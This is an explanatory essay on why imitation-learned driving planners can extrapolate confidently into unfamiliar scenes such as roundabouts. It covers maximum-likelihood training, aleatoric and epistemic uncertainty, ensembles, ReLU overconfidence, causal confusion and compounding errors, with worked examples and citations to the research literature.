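# Epistemic uncertainty in learned planners: why a model that fits expert demonstrations can extrapolate confidently into novel situations

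## Planning from demonstrations and the two kinds of uncertainty

A learned planner uses a model trained on data to choose a sequence of future positions or actions. Many learned planners use imitation learning, in which engineers record what an expert did in many situations and train a model to reproduce it. The approach suits driving because examples of competent behaviour are plentiful and trial and error on the road is dangerous, but it is weakest in situations that nobody recorded.

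A planner that has learned only from drives in a town of right-angled junctions will still produce a plan for the next few seconds when the car reaches a roundabout. That plan may run straight across the central island, and the planner can score it as highly as an ordinary turn in town. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) set up this case in CARLA, a driving simulator. They trained planners in a map called Town01 and tested them on roundabouts, hills and oddly angled turns, none of which occur there. Such scenes are out of distribution, meaning that they are rare or absent in the training distribution (the range and frequency of situations from which the demonstrations are drawn).

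### What training rewards and what a test score measures

The training data are pairs (x, y), where x is the observed situation and y is what the expert did next. *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control* (Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine, 2018) introduced the planner that Filos and colleagues later improved on. Its expert was CARLA's autopilot, a rule-based driving program, which drove in Town01 among 100 other vehicles for over 900 episodes of 100 seconds, about 25 hours. In this dataset, each x holds a laser scan of the surroundings on a 200-by-200 grid, the vehicle's last few positions and the state of the traffic light. Each y is a list of 40 positions on the ground, ten per second, so a plan covers four seconds.

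An imitative model q(y|x; θ) assigns a probability density to every possible plan y in situation x, and θ stands for the weights of the neural network that computes it. Training looks for the weights that make the recorded plans as probable as possible:

θ* = argmax over θ of the average, over all pairs (x, y) in the dataset, of log q(y|x; θ)

This is maximum-likelihood training. The density has to add up to one over all plans, so the model can raise it on one plan only by lowering it on others, and the best it can do is match the distribution of the expert's plans. This holds only for situations in the dataset, because the average contains no term for any other situation.

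Researchers check the result on pairs kept out of training. Rhinehart and colleagues split their episodes at random into 60,701 training scenes, 7,586 validation scenes and 7,567 test scenes. A good score on the test scenes shows that the model has not merely memorised the training scenes, but it shows less about anything else than people tend to assume. The test score estimates what Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in their standard survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, call the model's risk, which is its expected loss over the distribution that supplied both the training and the test pairs. An expected loss weights each situation by how often it comes up. Roundabouts never come up in Town01, so their weight is zero, and two models that behave identically in Town01 but differently at a roundabout get the same score.

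Driving in a second town is a harder test, but not as much harder as it sounds. In every trial with other traffic in Town02, which the model had not seen, the best version of the planner by Rhinehart and colleagues reached its destination without a collision. But Filos and colleagues found that a planner of the same design completed only about a fifth of their roundabout trials.

### The deep imitative model

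Rhinehart and colleagues call their design a deep imitative model. It builds the density of a whole plan out of one small prediction per time step:

q(y|x; θ) = N(s₁; μ₁, Σ₁) × N(s₂; μ₂, Σ₂) × … × N(s_T; μ_T, Σ_T)

Here s₁ to s_T are the successive positions in the plan, and N is a two-dimensional Gaussian (a bell curve). The network computes the centre μ and spread Σ of each Gaussian from the situation x and the earlier positions in the plan; "autoregressive" refers to this dependence on earlier positions. It computes each centre by adding a learned correction to the position the car would reach at constant velocity. Although each Gaussian has only one peak, the distribution over whole plans can have several, because a slight drift to the left in the first steps moves all the later centres to the left. Plans sampled at the same junction can therefore turn either way.

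So far the model describes how the expert might drive, and the passenger's destination plays no part. A route planner supplies a goal G, and a goal likelihood p(G|y) measures how well a plan serves it, for instance by a Gaussian that is highest for plans ending exactly at the goal. By Bayes' rule the probability of a plan, given both the scene and the goal, is proportional to the product of the two. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the planner looks for the plan that maximises it:

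y* = argmax over y of [ log q(y|x; θ) + log p(G|y) ]

The search begins with a random plan and shifts it step by step in whichever direction raises the sum, until the sum stops rising. A simple controller then converts the plan into steering, throttle and braking. After the car moves a short way, the planner starts again from the new situation.

The planner depends heavily on the density q in this sum. When Rhinehart and colleagues placed all the route points on the wrong side of the road and loosened the goal term, the planner still spent under 4% of its time in the wrong lane. It finished all ten trials in Town01 and seven of ten in Town02. That is impressive, but relying on q this much is also dangerous. In the basic version of the objective, no other term penalises a plan for mounting a kerb. The car stays on the road because log q is low for plans that leave it. If log q is wrongly high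 for a plan across a traffic island, the goal term will not correct the error.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

At a T-junction in Town01, the autopilot sometimes turns left and sometimes right. More recordings would give more exact proportions but would not remove the spread in outcomes. This irreducible spread is called aleatoric uncertainty, and the textbook example is a coin toss. But whether uncertainty is aleatoric depends on the information the model receives. OATML's blog post *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020), on the paper by Filos and colleagues, uses the same junction and notes that the uncertainty shrinks once the driver has a goal. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the general point that adding a feature to the input x can separate outcomes that had overlapped, so the two kinds of uncertainty are relative to a setting.

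At the roundabout, by contrast, a competent driver does something fairly definite: give way, go round the island in the prescribed direction, and leave at the right exit. The Town01 recordings are compatible with models that reproduce this behaviour and with models that behave quite differently, and epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right.

A single trained density can express only aleatoric uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show why with a coin that lands heads with unknown probability α. Someone who knows the coin is fair puts the chance of heads at 1/2. Someone who knows nothing about the coin, and treats every α between 0 and 1 as equally likely, averages over them and also gets 1/2, so the number doesn't reveal how much either person knows. A driving model's output can be ambiguous in the same way. At the T-junction, the model may put half its density on the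 left turn because half the recorded drives went left. At a roundabout, it may produce the same split simply because of where its weights ended up after training.

The spread Σ may widen in an unfamiliar scene, which would serve as a warning, but nothing in training requires it to. The network computes Σ with weights fitted to the same scenes as everything else, so in a new scene the spread is as much an extrapolation as the centre. If the spread is narrow, the model gives a very high density to a path that no demonstration supports. *Robust Imitative Planning*, a 2019 workshop paper by Tigas, Filos and colleagues, concludes that in deep imitative models with one fixed set of weights, the density carries no information about whether the scene is familiar.

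More training data reduces epistemic uncertainty only when it is informative about what the learner doesn't know. Many accounts, including the OATML post, omit this condition, which matters for planners. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a world with two regions and one hidden yes-or-no fact. All the training data come from the first region, where outcomes are fair coin flips whatever the hidden fact is. In the second region, the hidden fact determines the outcome. However much data the learner collects in the first region, its uncertainty about the second stays at one bit, but a single observation from the second region removes all of it.

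The construction describes the case of the car if the first region is town streets and the second is roundabouts. Another thousand hours in Town01 would be of little use, but one demonstration at a roundabout might help a lot. Young also analyses a noisy version, in which a small fraction η of the data comes from the second region. The uncertainty then falls only once the number of samples is of the order of 1/η. If one scene in 100,000 contained a roundabout, a random sample the size of the Town01 training set would more likely than not contain none. The construction is harsher than real driving in one respect. Roundabouts share kerbs, lane markings and other cars with ordinary streets, so town data must constrain behaviour there to some degree. Still, epistemic uncertainty has to be defined as uncertainty that more *relevant* data would reduce.

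### Keeping more than one model

The Bayesian way to represent this kind of uncertainty is to put weights on many possible models instead of picking one. Before seeing data, each setting θ of the network's weights has some prior probability p(θ). The dataset D then changes these probabilities according to how well each model accounts for it:

p(θ|D) = p(D|θ) × p(θ) / p(D)

The result is the posterior, the weight each possible model should have after the data have been seen. Suppose two models give every Town01 recording the same density, but at a roundabout one drives around the island and the other drives over it. Their likelihoods p(D|θ) are equal, so the ratio of their posterior weights is the same as the ratio of their prior weights. The posterior therefore keeps both models and their disagreement about the roundabout. Maximum-likelihood training returns only one of the two, and which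 one can depend on accidents such as the random initial parameters.

Filos and colleagues describe the deep imitative model as a planner that takes a single θ from the posterior and ignores the rest. Computing the exact posterior is infeasible for a network of realistic size, so they approximate it with an ensemble of models trained separately on the same task.

### How the idea developed, and the argument in outline

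This worry is about as old as neural-network driving. For *ALVINN* (1988), Pomerleau trained a small network on 1,200 simulated road images to output a steering direction. On new simulated images, it came within two steps of the correct direction on a 45-step scale about 90% of the time, and it steered a van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. Pomerleau warned that a network trained with too little variety would perform poorly once it took over from the human driver. At a fork, the network could also output two conflicting directions and swing between them, a separate problem caused by aleatoric uncertainty.

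Four years later, Pomerleau tried to make such a network signal when its input was unfamiliar. *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* added outputs that reconstructed the camera image from the network's compressed internal representation. On a drive that began on a one-lane road, like those in training, and ended on a two-lane street, the reconstruction error rose and fell with the steering error (correlation 0.92). The system used this error to set the vehicle's speed and to choose between networks trained for different roads. According to Pomerleau, the method worked because the network had few internal units and a narrow training set. Large modern networks do not meet these conditions. The method also scored the image as a whole, so it could flag an unfamiliar scene but not indicate which plan would still be safe in it.

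Tigas and colleagues studied the question at the level of individual plans. They compared a single deep imitative model with planners that combined an ensemble of such models. Performance was similar in Town01, but the combined planners did better at roundabouts. They took this as evidence that a model can fit the demonstrations and still extrapolate confidently, with catastrophic results. Filos and colleagues developed the method further in 2020, adding a numerical measure of disagreement between the models, a set of unfamiliar road scenes for testing, and a variant that queries the expert for help.

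1. Maximum-likelihood training produces a model that fits the demonstrations closely and scores well on held-out ones from the same training distribution.
2. Out of distribution, the demonstrations leave the model's output undetermined. Many models fit them equally well and give different answers there.
3. A single model gives no reliable warning of this, because its density expresses the spread in the expert's behaviour and leaves out the uncertainty about which model is right.
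4. The planner searches for the plan with the highest score, and the car follows it. If the model wrongly gives some dangerous plan a very high score, the search is likely to find that plan.
5. The proposed remedy is to keep several models that fit the data, score each plan with all of them, and prefer plans that none of them scores badly. Where the models disagree too much about every plan, the system hands the decision to a human.

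The remedy is the most debatable of the five steps. It helps only if the models differ at the roundabout, and training them on the same recordings does not guarantee that they will. Hüllermeier and Waegeman caution more generally that if the world can depart from the training data in ways nobody can rule out, assessing the uncertainty becomes as hard as making the prediction.

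## Why a good fit does not settle behaviour in new situations

Three demonstrations are enough to show how little a perfect fit settles. Let the situation be a single number x and the plan a single number y, and let the expert always choose y = x. The demonstrations are the pairs (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Two models of them are:

f(x) = x

g(x) = x + 0.5x(x − 1)(x − 2)

At each recorded point, one factor of the extra term in g is zero, so both models fit perfectly and have the same training loss. At x = 5, the extra term is 0.5 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 30, so f predicts 5 and g predicts 35.

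Infinitely many curves like g fit the demonstrations. Replacing the 0.5 with any other number c gives a model that still passes through all three demonstrations but predicts 5 + 60c at x = 5, which can be any number. A held-out demonstration at x = 0.5 would rule out g, which predicts about 0.69 there. But a further factor of (x − 0.5) would correct the fit at that point, and the prediction at x = 5 could still be any number. The same method works for any finite set of demonstrations.

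Suppose each model also outputs a standard deviation σ, as a deep imitative model does. Both curves pass through every demonstration exactly, so maximum-likelihood training pushes σ down to the smallest value the designers allow, say 0.1. If σ stays at 0.1 away from the data, f predicts 5 ± 0.1 at x = 5 and g predicts 35 ± 0.1. If an expert chose 5, that choice would be 300 standard deviations from g's prediction. The small σ describes only how closely the demonstrations lie around each curve.

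When data is noisy, two functions can fit it equally well without agreeing exactly. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares sin(x) with a ninth-degree polynomial that approximates it. The two differ by less than 0.01 between −π and π, so with enough noise no test on that interval can tell them apart. But at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

Nobody fitting three points by hand would choose g. In training, too, the network's architecture, starting weights and optimisation method make some continuations of the curve more likely than others. They determine the output at x = 5, so it matters which continuations real networks tend to produce.

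### Straight lines and rising confidence

Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. As long as no unit switches between the two, the whole network computes one affine function Vx + a, where x is the input, V is a matrix and a is a constant vector. The input space therefore divides into finitely many flat-sided regions, each with its own affine function.

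Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, worked out what this means for classifiers. A classifier computes a score f_k for each class k and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, exp(f_k) divided by the sum of exp(f_r) over all classes r. Their theorem takes almost any input x and multiplies it by a growing factor α. As α increases, the probability of one class tends to 1. The proof has three steps:

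1. The regions are convex, so a straight ray that leaves a region can never re-enter it. Because there are finitely many regions, the ray must at some point enter one that it never leaves.
2. In that last region every score is a straight line in α, namely α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k, where v_k is the row of V for class k and ⟨v_k, x⟩ is its dot product with x. Provided that no two rows are identical, one class has the steepest slope, except in rare directions where two classes tie.
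3. The probability of the steepest class is 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−αd_r + e_r)), where d_r is its lead in slope over class r, e_r is a constant, and the sum runs over the other classes. Every d_r is positive, so every term in the sum shrinks to zero.

If the scores of two classes have slopes of 2 and 1 in α and equal constants, the steeper class gets a probability of 73% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 5 and 99.995% at α = 10. The model's confidence rises in this way whether or not the steeper class is the correct one.

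Hein and colleagues checked the theorem on image classifiers. They generated images of random noise and looked for the smallest number by which they could multiply each image to bring the classifier to 99.9% confidence. Over 10,000 trials, the median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and 8.1 for one trained on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Most of the multiplied images are not valid because their brightness exceeds the permitted maximum. When the researchers moved the values back into the permitted range, more than 98% of the images still received over 95% confidence.

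Unscaled noise had a weaker effect. The digit classifier's average confidence was 46% on this noise and 99% on real digits, while the CIFAR-10 classifier's was 83% on the noise and 95% on real images. The theorem describes the limit that confidence approaches as inputs are scaled up, and confidence on unfamiliar inputs of ordinary size can be well below it.

The effect also depends on the architecture. Hein and colleagues proved that a radial basis function network, whose scores fade with distance from the training points, assigns nearly equal probabilities far from those points. Dividing all the scores by a constant does not help ReLU networks. Training for low confidence on noise raised the median multiplier for CIFAR-10 from 8.1 to 45.3, but left it at 9.9 for the 100-class version of the dataset. Approximate Bayesian methods can reduce the overconfidence.

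### What carries over to a planner

A planner with Gaussian outputs predicts a centre μ and a spread σ for each future position, rather than classes. If the network contains only ReLUs and affine layers, the first two steps of the proof still hold, and μ is a straight line in α far along any ray. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the result with networks trained on y = x² between −3 and 3. Beyond x = 3, a ReLU network roughly keeps the slope it had at the edge of the data and follows the line 6x − 9. At x = 6 that gives 27 instead of 36, and the gap keeps growing. A network with GELUs, the smoother units common in transformers (the architecture behind most language models), diverged in a similar way, returning about 1,100 instead of 40,000 at x = 200.

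The third step depends on the softmax, so it does not carry over to a network that predicts a spread. Because a spread must be positive, a common design lets the network output any number s and sets σ = exp(s). Far along a ray, s also changes linearly with distance. If s increases, σ grows exponentially, which clearly signals uncertainty. If s decreases, σ shrinks towards zero and the model becomes ever more certain. The theorem does not determine which happens.

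When σ does shrink, the problem is worse for the planner than for the classifier, because a density has no upper bound, unlike a probability, which cannot exceed 1. Over a plan of 40 two-dimensional positions, cutting σ to a tenth of its value at every step raises the highest possible log-density by about 184.

Normalisation layers also change how a network behaves far from its training data. Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied infinitely wide networks, trained to convergence and averaged over their random starting weights. They showed that some datasets make the output grow without bound if there is no layer normalisation, while a single such layer keeps it bounded for every dataset and every input. In tests with ordinary networks of two 128-unit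 layers, the plain network continued the trend at the edge of the data, and the normalised ones soon levelled off. Continuing the trend was correct for one of the test functions, a straight line.

In the same paper, Ziomek and colleagues generalise the f and g example. They prove that some networks with layer normalisation minimise the training loss and still have arbitrarily large outputs. The bound therefore comes from the way gradient descent reaches a solution, since a low training loss alone does not limit the outputs.

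It is less clear how much of this applies at a roundabout. Limit theorems about rays cover inputs such as a Town01 scene multiplied by ten, but at a roundabout the laser grid contains values of the usual size in an arrangement that the demonstrations lack. Hein's result proves that a network can fit its data well and still be confidently wrong elsewhere. Experiments must establish how often this happens on realistic inputs, and the best-known ones offer some evidence against such overconfidence.

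### The drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less familiar, predictions often move towards one fixed value. That value tends to lie close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the single output that minimises the average training loss when the model has to ignore its input:

f* = argmin over f of the average, over all training labels y, of L(f, y)

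Here L is the loss. For a classifier, f* is the frequency of each class in the training data. For a Gaussian output, it is the mean and spread of all the labels.

They tested image networks and a language model (DistilBERT) on eight datasets, using three losses: cross-entropy for classification, squared error for predicting rewards, and the Gaussian likelihood for regression. Some of the shifts were artificial, such as corrupted photographs and blurred faces. The natural shifts were sketches in place of photographs, skin lesions from patients in another country, new subtypes of familiar object classes, and product reviews by new users. The researchers kept only the reviews that the model had misclassified, which makes that shift larger than it would otherwise be.

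A simple classifier, trained to distinguish the new data from the training data, measured unfamiliarity. Its average confidence is 0.5 when the two look the same and 1 when it can always separate them. The distance between the predictions and the constant was measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ, or by squared error for the reward models. The more distinguishable the new data were, the closer the predictions were to the constant.

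The Gaussian models are the most relevant to planning. Their predicted spread increased as the inputs became more unfamiliar, so in these tests the spread of a single network did serve as a warning.

Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the later layers, whose weights respond strongly to only a few directions in the space of internal features. Unfamiliar inputs tend to produce features outside those directions, so the signal weakens from layer to layer. The output then depends mainly on the bias terms, the constants each layer adds regardless of the input. In the networks they examined, the accumulated constants were close to f*.

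Kang and colleagues also report two exceptions. Adversarial digit images, altered to mislead the classifier, moved its outputs further from the constant. In networks that estimated age from faces, blurring the pictures moved the predictions towards the constant, but adding speckled noise moved them away from it. The predicted ages rose with the noise, possibly because the networks had learned to treat rough texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input that contains a cue the network relies on can therefore produce a strong but wrong response. They could not predict which shifts would cause drift towards the constant.

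Rocha and colleagues reconcile this work with Hein's theorem by pointing to differences in architecture. They argue that softmax outputs and normalisation layers limit how far a network can diverge, while a plain regression network with few inputs has no such limit. This can be only part of the explanation, since Hein's theorem is about softmax classifiers, and Kang and colleagues saw similar internal behaviour with and without normalisation. Hein's theorem also concerns inputs scaled up indefinitely, whereas most of Kang's test images have ordinary pixel values but unusual content.

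More recently, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a different kind of drift in a robot arm, described in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*. They trained a diffusion policy, which produces a sequence of actions by gradually removing noise from a random one, on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup at different places on a table. They then moved the cup to new positions, added distracting objects and showed the cameras pictures of a cat and a dog. In every case the model replayed one of its training sequences almost exactly. Its similarity scores stayed close to 1, where 1 means an exact replay and 0.5 means a path halfway between two demonstrations. When the images were unfamiliar, the model mostly repeated the same one or two sequences.

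In this fallback, the model performs a single demonstration as smoothly as any other, and its motion doesn't show that the cup is gone. He and colleagues expect that larger datasets may lead to real generalisation, so the result may apply only to small datasets. It is still the closest available test of Kang and colleagues' question in imitation learning, which they had listed among the cases left to study.

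### When a constant plan is safe

Whether the drift towards a constant prediction helps depends on the constant. Kang and colleagues showed this with models that could either name the object in an image or abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining scored 0. One model predicted the reward of each option. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any given class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so this model's constant favours abstaining, and it abstained more often as the images became stranger. An ordinary classifier's constant is the class frequencies. The classifier almost never abstained, and although it scored about the same as the first model on familiar images, it lost far more points on strange ones.

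Like an ordinary classifier, an imitative planner can fall back on a constant prediction in unfamiliar scenes. This prediction is the mixture of everything the expert did in training, regardless of the scene. In a town, that mostly means driving ahead at normal speed, which at a roundabout would send the car towards the central island. Averaging can also produce a plan that no expert ever followed. If half of the recorded plans end 10 metres to the left and half end 10 metres to the right, the best-fitting single Gaussian is centred straight ahead.

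In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) tested a baseline in CARLA in which a car followed the path chosen by a deep imitative model at a constant speed, regardless of traffic. It hit another car in 71% of tasks.

A constant with a wide spread is safer than one with a narrow spread only if the system checks the spread. The planner in the previous section maximises log q(y|x) plus a goal term, and only log q keeps the car on the road. Moving one position in the plan 5 metres away from the centre lowers log q by 50 if σ = 0.5 metres, but by only 0.125 if σ = 10 metres. As the spread widens, the penalty for leaving the road almost disappears, so the goal term determines the route even though the model's output shows that it is uncertain.

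The drift is useful when the fallback is a cautious action, or when a separate check responds to a wide spread by choosing a cautious action. Whether an action is cautious depends on the setting. Stopping is sensible in an empty car park but dangerous on a level crossing. Rocha and colleagues add that a plausible constant may in some respects be more dangerous than a diverging output, because it arouses less suspicion.

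### Fitting the data with the wrong cue

The failures discussed so far involve inputs unlike the training data. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes failures in which the model relies on the wrong part of a familiar input. In its main example, a network learns to brake from camera images that include the dashboard, where a lamp lights up whenever the driver brakes. A network that brakes when the lamp is on fits the recordings very well. If each braking manoeuvre lasts 20 frames, the network matches the driver in all but the first. When the network drives, however, the lamp comes on only after the network brakes, so a network that waits for the lamp never starts braking.

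Causal confusion occurs when a model predicts the expert's action from something that accompanies the action without causing it. Like f and g, the lamp model and a model that responds to pedestrians both fit the recordings. Their predictions differ only when the lamp is on with no pedestrian present, or off with one present.

Wang and colleagues trained two networks of identical design to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, and gave one of them the car's recent path as an extra input. That network predicted held-out demonstrations better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99, but it drove worse, with 6.5 collisions against 3.4 and 2.9 human interventions against 1.3. The results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.7 on the higher collision figure. De Haan and colleagues, who reinterpret this experiment, found the same reversal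 in a controlled test with the video game Pong, in which they printed the expert's previous action as a digit in a corner of the screen. The digit lowered both the error on held-out demonstrations and the score in play.

Statistical analysis of the recordings also does not reliably separate the causes of the expert's actions from variables that merely accompany them. In a simple control task in which a car has to climb a hill, the irrelevant variable shared 0.65 bits of information with the expert's action, while one of the two real causes shared only 0.38. An intervention does separate them, such as switching the lamp on by hand and watching whether the expert brakes. De Haan and colleagues trained a network that could imitate the expert from any chosen subset of its inputs, then tested different subsets in the environment. On the simpler tasks, a few dozen trials were enough to identify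 the real causes.

Later work has found the same problem in many forms. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies imitators that receive a history of observations and learn to repeat the previous action. A car that is stopped in one frame is usually stopped in the next, so a driving network can learn to stay stopped. Samsami and colleagues measured this in the planners described in the previous section. In Town01, where both planners had been trained, the deep imitative model stood still for at least 15 seconds in 40% of tasks and hit another car in 25%. For robust imitative planning, the ensemble method of Filos and colleagues, the figures were 42% and 35%.

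Samsami and colleagues' remedy compresses the scene into 128 variables, picks two that help to predict the car's speed, and sets the speed from those. It reduced total failures in Town01 from 65% to 20%, but a version that used all 128 variables failed in 22%. Most of the gain must therefore have come from other parts of the design, perhaps predicting speed separately.

The problem persists in current robots. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) reports that a robot's performance dropped drastically after a mild change to the surroundings of the cube it had to handle. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) review similar findings for vision-language-action models, which are robot policies built on pretrained vision and language models. Many of these models respond to the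 camera view and largely ignore changes in the instruction. Apart from repeatedly asking an expert, which is laborious, each remedy so far has been specific to one case, and Guo and colleagues regard the problem as unsolved. They also note that some researchers reject causal confusion as the explanation and instead blame the shift in inputs that occurs when a model acts on its own predictions.

More data need not help, as a case from Guo and colleagues shows. They wanted a small network to learn corrections to a robot model's actions. The correct output is the human's action minus the model's. If the network receives the model's action as an input, it can cancel that action exactly, and it must then learn the human's whole action from scratch. Guo and colleagues prove that learning the correction from this input is equivalent to learning the whole action, for any amount of data. After they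 removed the model's action from the inputs, two hours of human corrections raised the success rate on a socket-insertion task from 10% to 53%.

### Wrong, arbitrary and without warning

Accounts of these failures often conflate claims that need different evidence. The claim that an output is wrong, for example, can be established only by comparing the output with what an expert would do in the new situation, because networks sometimes extrapolate very well. Rocha and colleagues point out that a ReLU network trained on the function |x|, on an interval that includes the corner, extends both straight lines almost perfectly beyond that interval, because |x|, like the network's output, is made of straight pieces. *Into the danger zone* (2026) notes that networks in scientific computing often generalise much further beyond their training data than pessimistic guarantees imply. How far a network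 can extrapolate reliably depends on how regular the true function is.

An output is arbitrary if another model with an equally good fit could just as easily have produced a different one. Retraining from new starting weights is a partial test of this. In the opening example, f's prediction of 5 may be correct, but the demonstrations did not establish it. An output can also be wrong without being arbitrary in practice. When Rocha and colleagues trained 15 GELU networks of different sizes on y = x², 14 diverged on both sides and one levelled off on the left. Disagreement between separately trained models can reveal arbitrary outputs, but not an error that they all make in the same way.

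Researchers can test whether a model's reported uncertainty gives a warning by comparing the spread of its predictions in familiar and unfamiliar situations. Kang's Gaussian models usually passed this test, even where their central predictions were poor. The network that uses the dashboard lamp as its cue to brake would probably fail it. A detector of unfamiliar scenes might not help either, because the recordings include a pedestrian ahead with the lamp still off at the start of every braking manoeuvre.

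## How acting on a model and searching for plans enlarge its errors

A model that predicts an expert's steering accurately can still drive badly. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a racing-game car steered by a linear regression trained to predict a player's steering angles from screenshots. The model's error on held-out recordings was close to its training error, but the car still failed three or four times per lap, and more recordings did not fix this.

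A held-out test leaves out feedback and search, which can each turn a small error into a large one. In use, the model's actions change the situations it encounters next, whereas its prediction about one recorded scene doesn't affect the next scene. This feedback can enlarge a small error even if every drive begins on a familiar street. A planner also searches for the plan with the highest score, which is often a plan the model has scored too high.

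### How one mistake leads to the next

If the car steers slightly too far to the right, it ends up closer to the kerb than the expert usually drove. The model was trained on few demonstrations from that position, so its next output is more likely to be wrong and may take the car even closer to the kerb.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost. Let a drive consist of T decisions (T is the horizon), each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the imitator's error rate, meaning how often its decision differs from the expert's in situations that the expert visits. If every mistake stayed a single mistake, a drive would contain about Tε of them. Their bound is much weaker:

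J(imitator) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

Here J is the expected total cost of a drive. The bound follows from three steps:

1. Let the imitator and the expert drive from the same starting point with the same chance events. Their drives are identical until the first decision on which they differ.
2. Until then, the imitator meets only situations that the expert meets. The probability that they first differ at step t is therefore at most ε_t, the error rate at that step in the expert's situations. Over the whole drive, these rates add up to Tε.
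3. After the first difference, the demonstrations guarantee nothing, so the imitator may pay the full cost of 1 at every remaining step. There are at most T such steps, and T × Tε = T²ε.

A car that decides ten times per second makes 100 decisions in ten seconds. With an error rate of one in a thousand, it would make 0.1 mistakes on average if one mistake did not lead to others, but the bound allows an extra cost of 10. If the errors are spread evenly over the drive, the same argument gives about 5, because a later mistake affects fewer remaining steps. Over twenty seconds, the average doubles to 0.2, while the bound quadruples to 40.

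Mistakes do compound in some problems. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training the model receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own previous prediction. One mistake then makes the later predictions wrong until another mistake happens to cancel it. At an error rate of one in a thousand, the formula for this example gives 4.7 expected mistakes over 100 steps and 17.7 over 200.

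Driving errors are often easier to correct, because a good driver who finds the car half a metre off course can steer back within a second or two. Ross and colleagues use u for the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The bound then becomes J(expert) + uTε, which grows only in proportion to T when u is small. But here ε is the error rate in the situations that the *imitator* visits. Recordings of an expert who drives well contain few recoveries, so a low error rate on them doesn't guarantee a low one near the kerb. The DAgger algorithm, which has the expert label situations that the imitator has driven into, reduced the failures in Bagnell's racing game to nearly zero with the same number of examples.

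### When training on log loss prevents quadratic growth

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that how well learning from recordings alone scales with task length depends on the training loss. For more than a decade, researchers had commonly taken the quadratic bound as proof that it scales badly. Foster, Block and Misra studied log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the expert's action. Minimising log loss is the same as the maximum-likelihood training used for the deep imitative model.

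Their argument concerns the share of drives in which the imitator departs from the expert at least once. If R is the largest total reward a drive can earn, the imitator loses at most R times this share. Ross and Bagnell bound this share by Tε, which can be far too pessimistic. An error rate of one in a thousand over 100 decisions might mean one error in each of 10% of drives, or 100 errors in each of 0.1% of drives. The resulting loss can be a hundred times greater when the errors are spread across more drives.

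Foster and colleagues limit the share directly. Added up over a drive, the log loss is minus the log-probability of the expert's whole sequence of actions, so training fits the distribution of whole drives. The error of such a fit depends on the number n of demonstrated drives and the number |Π| of candidate policies (rules for choosing actions), and the length of the drives does not enter. The share of drives with a departure is also the same whether the expert or the imitator is driving, since the two coincide until they first differ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result for a deterministic expert is:

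J(expert) − J(imitator) ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

In this formula, J is the expected total reward. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrated drives and δ = 0.05, the imitator loses at most 14% of R, however long the drive. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R equals the number of steps, and this maximum loss grows in proportion to that number instead of its square.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

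- One of the candidate policies is exactly the expert's. Bagnell calls assumptions of this kind generally far too strict.
- The policy uses the same parameters at every step. With separate parameters for each step, log |Π| grows with the horizon and the quadratic growth returns.
- The expert always does the same thing in the same situation. For an expert who varies, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the horizon.
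- The imitator starts from the same distribution of situations as the expert, in a world that works the same way.

The two results are compatible because Ross and Bagnell take an error rate as given and allow the errors to fall in the worst possible pattern, while Foster and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, log loss rules out that pattern. Neither result covers a car trained only in Town01 that arrives at a roundabout, because both measure the fit on situations from the expert's own drives.

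### Why continuous actions can be worse

Both arguments count the decisions on which the imitator and the expert differ, which makes sense for a choice between left and right. But a steering angle is continuous, so the imitator will almost always be off by a tiny amount. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which a learner trained on n samples gets within 1/n of the expert's action but still has an expected mismatch rate ε of 100%, which makes the quadratic bound useless. The imitator's performance then depends on whether tiny differences grow or die away.

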